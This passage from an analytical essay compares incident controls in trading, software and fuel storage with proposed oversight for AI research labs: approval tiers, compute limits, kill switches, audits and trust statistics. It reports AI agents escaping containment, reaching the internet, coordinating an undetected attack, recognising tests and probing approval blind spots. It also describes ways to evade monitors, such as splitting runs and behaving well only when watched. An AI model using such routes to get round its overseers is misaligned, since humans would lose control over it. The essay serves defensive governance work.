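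But both training pauses followed an escape, and OpenAI decided for itself when to end each one. By 11 September, with Astra already on sale, demand for computing was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A firm under such strong commercial pressure has good reasons to end a pause quickly, even if everyone involved is sincere.

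Competition is the main argument against a laboratory promising to stop on its own. If it pauses for six months and its rivals continue, the most advanced models may come from less careful companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though Siddiqui noted that agreement could be difficult. OpenAI also supports international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop.

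Critics answer that this reasoning lets every company wait for the others. On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" for warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited the withdrawn commitments to pause. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatories, ranging from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development.

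The critics have the better case on one point. A public promise to pause may fail under pressure, but everyone can see when a company breaks it. Without the promise, outsiders have to argue about whether the company's judgement was reasonable, usually with less information than the company has. But their argument doesn't remove the problem of less careful rivals, which only a rule that binds all the leading laboratories could do.

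The US government has so far chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and on 3 December the White House announced deadlines for implementing it. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

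The auditors should therefore be in place a month before the standards they will presumably use. The audits' value will depend on what the companies let the auditors see and whether the auditors look for missing controls, which Knight's own compliance reviews did not do. An auditor of an AI laboratory could similarly confirm that every alert reached the right team without asking which training runs had no monitoring.

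## What the cases share and how far they apply to AI research

The failures in trading, banking, software, fuel storage and AI research look alike, even though the harm took between nine seconds and several days to develop.

| Case | What set the tier | Who or what could stop the action | How fast harm grew | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | The type of action: routine orders needed no approval | Staff, by disconnecting the router | About $10 million lost a minute | The firm's limits had no link to order entry |
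| US markets, May 2010 | The size of the price fall | Automatic halts | More than 5% in four and a half minutes | The market-wide trigger was too high |
| Citigroup, 2022 | The value of the order | Automatic blocks and the trader | About $100 million of shares sold a minute | The basket's total had no hard block |
| Swedbank, 2022 | The timing of the change | The approval board | 1.7 million deposits stopped, with errors lasting six days | Staff did not consult the board |
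| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Whether the update was code or data | The company, by withdrawing the update | Millions of computers in 78 minutes | Data skipped the staged release |
| Buncefield, 2005 | The level in the tank | An automatic switch | Overflow two and a half hours after the gauge stuck | The switch's test lever had disabled it |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Written rules that no gate enforced | Nobody, once the agent sent the command | Nine seconds | The deletion had no delay |
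| OpenAI, September 2026 | The model's stage of development | Monitoring software and staff | The job ran for more than two and a half hours | Containment, then the kill switch |

The controls that worked best were mostly automatic, with thresholds that people had chosen in advance. Examples are the five-second pause in futures trading in 2010 and the hard blocks that stopped more than half of Citigroup's mistaken basket. In most of the other cases, people with the authority to stop the action were available, but they found out late or their instruments misled them. All of these cases were officially documented because something went wrong, so they can't show how often such controls succeed.

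### A hypothetical laboratory

To see how these controls might work in AI research, imagine a laboratory that does three frontier training runs a year and has agents running 10,000 small experiments a day. All numbers for this laboratory are illustrative.

If people spent five minutes reviewing every experiment, the work would take

10,000 × 5 minutes = 50,000 minutes, or about 833 staff hours a day.

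That is more than 100 people doing nothing else. Reviewing 1% of the experiments would take about 8 hours, or one person's working day.

Reviewing a random 1% of experiments would almost certainly miss a single bad one, but it is good at detecting widespread faults. If 5% of experiments had the same fault, the day's 100 reviews would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in 1,000 had it, the chance would be 9.5%. Software limits therefore have to be the main safeguard, and people should spend their time on actions that affect more than one experiment.

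| Tier | Actions | Who or what authorises them |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Experiments of up to 100 GPU-hours (one AI chip running for 100 hours) in a sealed environment | Software, with people reviewing a random 1% afterwards |
| Shared | Changes to code, training data or safety tests that other projects use | An automated reviewer and a person outside the project |
| Large | Experiments above 100 GPU-hours, or any that need network access | The project's leader and a safety reviewer |
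| Frontier | Starting or continuing a frontier training run, letting staff use the model, and releasing it | Two named executives, one of whom has no responsibility for products |

These tiers control one action at a time. An agent could still split a training run of 50,000 GPU-hours into 500 routine experiments, each starting from the model that the last one saved. The laboratory would also need aggregate limits.

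| What the limit covers | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|
| Compute | 250,000 GPU-hours a day for all routine experiments, and 10,000 a week for any one project |
| Network access | No internet connection, and no contact with internal services outside an approved list |
| Agents | 2,000 running at once, and 50 on any one task |
| Shared code | 40 changes a day |
| Training data | Between human reviews, agents may add or alter at most 0.1% of the data for the next frontier run |

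The project limit would stop the divided training run after 100 pieces. The network limit has to cover internal services because OpenAI's agents reached the internet through one in July 2026. The cap on code changes is based on the reviewers' capacity, as 40 changes at half an hour each take 20 staff hours a day. The limit on training data is the weakest, since a few bad examples could matter more than thousands of harmless ones.

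Software would halt a job immediately if:

- it reached the internet or contacted an unapproved machine;
- an agent tried to change its own permissions, limits or monitoring;
- the monitoring system stopped receiving data from it;
- the job took its project past an aggregate limit.

Less certain alerts would go to a person, and the job would stop if nobody cleared the alert within 30 minutes, the period OpenAI chose. About 208 more experiments would start across the laboratory in that time, so software should at least hold new ones from the same project. A halt need not stop all work, as in August, when OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold while smaller ones continued.

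Named people would decide whether to raise a limit, allow an exception, restart work after a halt, change the monitoring, or accept a safety result as grounds for releasing a model. Many organisations would struggle even to establish who was responsible. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

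Naming a responsible person is also of little use if that person can't explain what they approved. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, completing most of each task from a general request. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without help from AI. If they can't, the company would not be allowed to release anything that depends on the work until they can.

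A modest number of audits could expose a widespread problem. If staff didn't understand a quarter of the laboratory's projects, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they didn't understand 5%, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. According to the proposal, no known published scheme makes this kind of understanding a condition for continuing development.

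### Research risk has no unit

Knight Capital could set a limit of $2 million because a trading position has a price, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the danger added by a day's AI experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects progress and oversight. They include the number of times AI systems try to subvert research and the extent of AI's role in high-stakes decisions. The paper recommends using the measures together because none is reliable alone.

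This leaves open what value would be too high. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some similar figures, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, neither has proposed a level at which the figures would trigger a limit.

Many safety systems measure something other than harm. A fuel depot measures the level in a tank rather than expected injuries, and a stock exchange halts trading when an index falls, without calculating investors' losses. An AI laboratory can similarly limit compute, network connections and permissions. A measure shared by several companies might also help. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one of several tests for when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI has not proposed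 an exact threshold.

Substitute measures work well for escapes, because a job that should have no internet access either has it or doesn't. They work less well for dangerous progress, because the capability that a given amount of compute can produce keeps changing. If researchers halve the compute required for the same result every year, a limit of 10,000 GPU-hours will allow as much in two years as 40,000 does today. The first stock market triggers had the opposite problem, becoming too strict as prices rose. Someone would have to lower the compute limits regularly, even though every project would presumably ask for more.

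### Some flaws take months to appear

A canary release works when a fault raises the error rate within hours or days, but an AI experiment can run without errors and still give the wrong answer. A bug that makes a safety test pass every model wouldn't crash anything, and the laboratory may rely on the results for months. A flaw in training data may matter only after the laboratory has trained a large model on it. By then the flaw may be undetectable, and correcting it would mean retraining the model.

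Even behaviour that leaves records can go unnoticed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had worked together for months beforehand without OpenAI's staff noticing. The problem grew outside the "highest risk workloads" that the company monitored closely.

A laboratory would do better to adopt the proof test used in chemical plants than to run the canary for longer. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar test for research, in which an AI system is told to sabotage experiments in a controlled setting and the company measures how often its oversight catches the sabotage. In the hypothetical laboratory, staff might plant 50 faults a month in code, data and safety results. If the reviewers and monitoring software found 40 of them, the detection rate would be 80%, with a plausible range of about 67% to 89%.

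The rate for real flaws would probably be lower, because people can plant only the faults they have thought of. For the few results that decide whether a model goes into use, a second team should therefore repeat the test with code it wrote separately. If each test misses a dangerous model one time in ten and the errors are independent, both will miss it one time in 100. If both teams use the same faulty data, the second test adds very little, just as a second alarm adds little when it relies on the same stuck gauge. Repeating tests this way is expensive, so most would be run only once.

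### Models may respond to being watched

A valve behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present, but according to Chan and colleagues, frontier models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives the example of an Apollo Research evaluation in which one of Anthropic's models often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

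Sampling could become useless if agents could tell which experiments people would review. If they misbehaved in 1% of the others, there would be about 99 bad experiments a day, and reviewers would see none of them.

Models can also search for weaknesses in a barrier, which engineers don't have to allow for when they calculate the risk of a petrol tank overflowing. OpenAI warns that a model working on long tasks can learn the blind spots of an approval system and get around it. If one attempt to pass a barrier has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

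A laboratory can reduce the problem by removing the difference between watched and unwatched work. It could record every experiment and wait until they finish to choose which ones to review, so that nothing during an experiment reveals whether it will be reviewed. Most employees would find such constant monitoring unacceptable, but it is practical for AI agents. The most important controls should also work regardless of the model's goals. Guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, described in the Singapore Consensus, calls for kill switches to run on a separate system that the agent can't tamper with.

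These measures should make the laboratory's daily samples much more trustworthy. They help less with pre-release tests, because a model will eventually meet situations that the laboratory could not reproduce, and it may recognise that those situations are real.

### Small experiments can add up to a major advance

Suppose that two of the laboratory's 10,000 daily experiments each find a way to make training 0.1% more efficient. Neither result would look important. But if the gains multiply, efficiency after a year will have risen by a factor of

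1.001^730 ≈ 2.07.

In practice the improvements would overlap, so the total would be smaller. The laboratory could still make a large advance without running any experiment that a reviewer would have stopped.

Existing controls for AI agents also fail to catch the combined effect of separate actions. Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for authorising agents' actions and compared ten kinds of mechanism against them. The least satisfied requirement was a limit on what an agent can learn by combining information from separately permitted actions, which every mechanism met only partially or not at all. They studied information rather than research progress, but in both cases checking each action on its own can't detect the combined effect. OpenAI found a similar problem with its long-running model, which could take a series of acceptable-looking steps towards an outcome that nobody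 would have approved.

A laboratory could measure the combined effect of its experiments directly. Once a month, it could train a small reference model with all the improvements it has adopted and compare the compute used with the figure at the last human review. If efficiency had risen by more than 25%, agents could adopt no further improvements until named people had examined the combined effect. At the rate in the example, this pause would occur about every four months. Other proposals include a cap on compute used to make models more capable and a mandatory delay before a company uses a new model in its own research.

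The monthly measurement would be a detective control. By the time it revealed a large advance, the laboratory would already know how to achieve that advance and could not unlearn the method. A new ability might also emerge without much change in efficiency. A compulsory delay would act earlier, but it would be unpopular with any company whose competitors did not face one.

### Letting agents earn autonomy

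The Singapore Consensus came out of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society. It accepts that people can't approve every step of a long task, and recommends that they make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between those points, people can watch without approving each step, review actions in batches, or use other AI systems to help them.

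The Consensus also recommends that agents start under close supervision and earn more autonomy by demonstrating reliability. Developers would use performance data to decide when to relax the approval requirements. In an IBM framework that the Consensus describes, an operator responding to trouble may first slow an agent down, then cut off its access to sensitive resources, and shut it down completely only in critical cases.

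Surapani and colleagues propose a similar set of tiers. An agent may do low-risk reading on its own while software logs it. For medium-risk operations, the system that receives the request must check it. High-consequence actions, such as payments, deletions and changes to permissions, need fresh approval from the owner. A risk score would determine which permitted actions need extra approval, but it could never override a firm prohibition.

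They also want approval requests to explain the action, the information that influenced it and the alternatives, such as approving it once or narrowing its scope. Such requests might have helped the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

Both sets of proposals fit the earlier cases well, but there is little evidence yet on how many accidents they would prevent. The Consensus notes that governance has not kept up with how companies already grant autonomy to agents. Its guidance on oversight lets developers decide what record is good enough, and they have an obvious interest in a low standard.

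### How long a record would have to be

Suppose that reviewers have checked *n* experiments and found no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 experiments, this is

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05.

A higher error rate would make a clean record even less likely, so statisticians treat 3,000 error-free trials as support for an error rate below about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is that low. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, explains that calculating such a probability also requires an assumption about how likely each possible error rate was before the trials.

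The number of trials required is roughly three divided by the error rate, which soon becomes impractical.

| Error rate | Error-free trials required | Time at 100 reviews a day | Errors at that rate in 10,000 daily experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days | 100 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days | 10 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days | 1 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 82 years | 1 every 100 days |

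If reviewers find one error, they need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support the same rate. Reviewers who find no errors also need more trials if they tend to miss some. They would need 3,750 if they catch 80% of errors, and about 22,000 if they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did.

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably good enough for routine experiments. A five-minute review costs about $8 at $100 an hour, so by the earlier rule for review, it is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about $10,000. The laboratory might still have ten errors a day, so the routine tier should include only actions with reversible effects.

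Frontier training runs are too rare for any realistic record to justify leaving decisions about them to software. At three a year, 3,000 runs would take 1,000 years. The record of small experiments is a poor substitute because a frontier run is meant to produce a model with new abilities.

All these figures assume that future cases resemble past ones, and that each trial is independent and has the same chance of failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) uses the same model of failures to calculate worst-case estimates of software reliability. But 3,000 experiments that agents copied from one template may amount to only a few independent tests. CrowdStrike's early updates had the same weakness. The agents must also have been unable to tell which experiments people would review, or the record would show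 only how they behave under observation.

Replacing the model also weakens the record. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an autonomous vehicle moves to a new environment. After 200 failure-free scenarios there, a conservative measure of confidence in the vehicle was 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old environment raised it only to about 0.899, and the gain was already levelling off. The old record helped, but less than experience in the new environment. If the laboratory replaced its main model every 90 days and required a fresh 30-day record each time, its agents would spend a third of their time on probation.

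*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes an approach called confidence bootstrapping. A developer begins with a small deployment, which limits the harm from early failures, and expands it as evidence of safe operation builds up. The laboratory could give a new model a tenth of the routine experiments, review more than 1% of them, and have a named person approve each expansion. Software would return the agents to the stricter tier after a serious error, a change of model or tools, or an expiry date. Random reviews would have to continue after the agents moved to the lower tier, because otherwise nobody would notice if they became less reliable.
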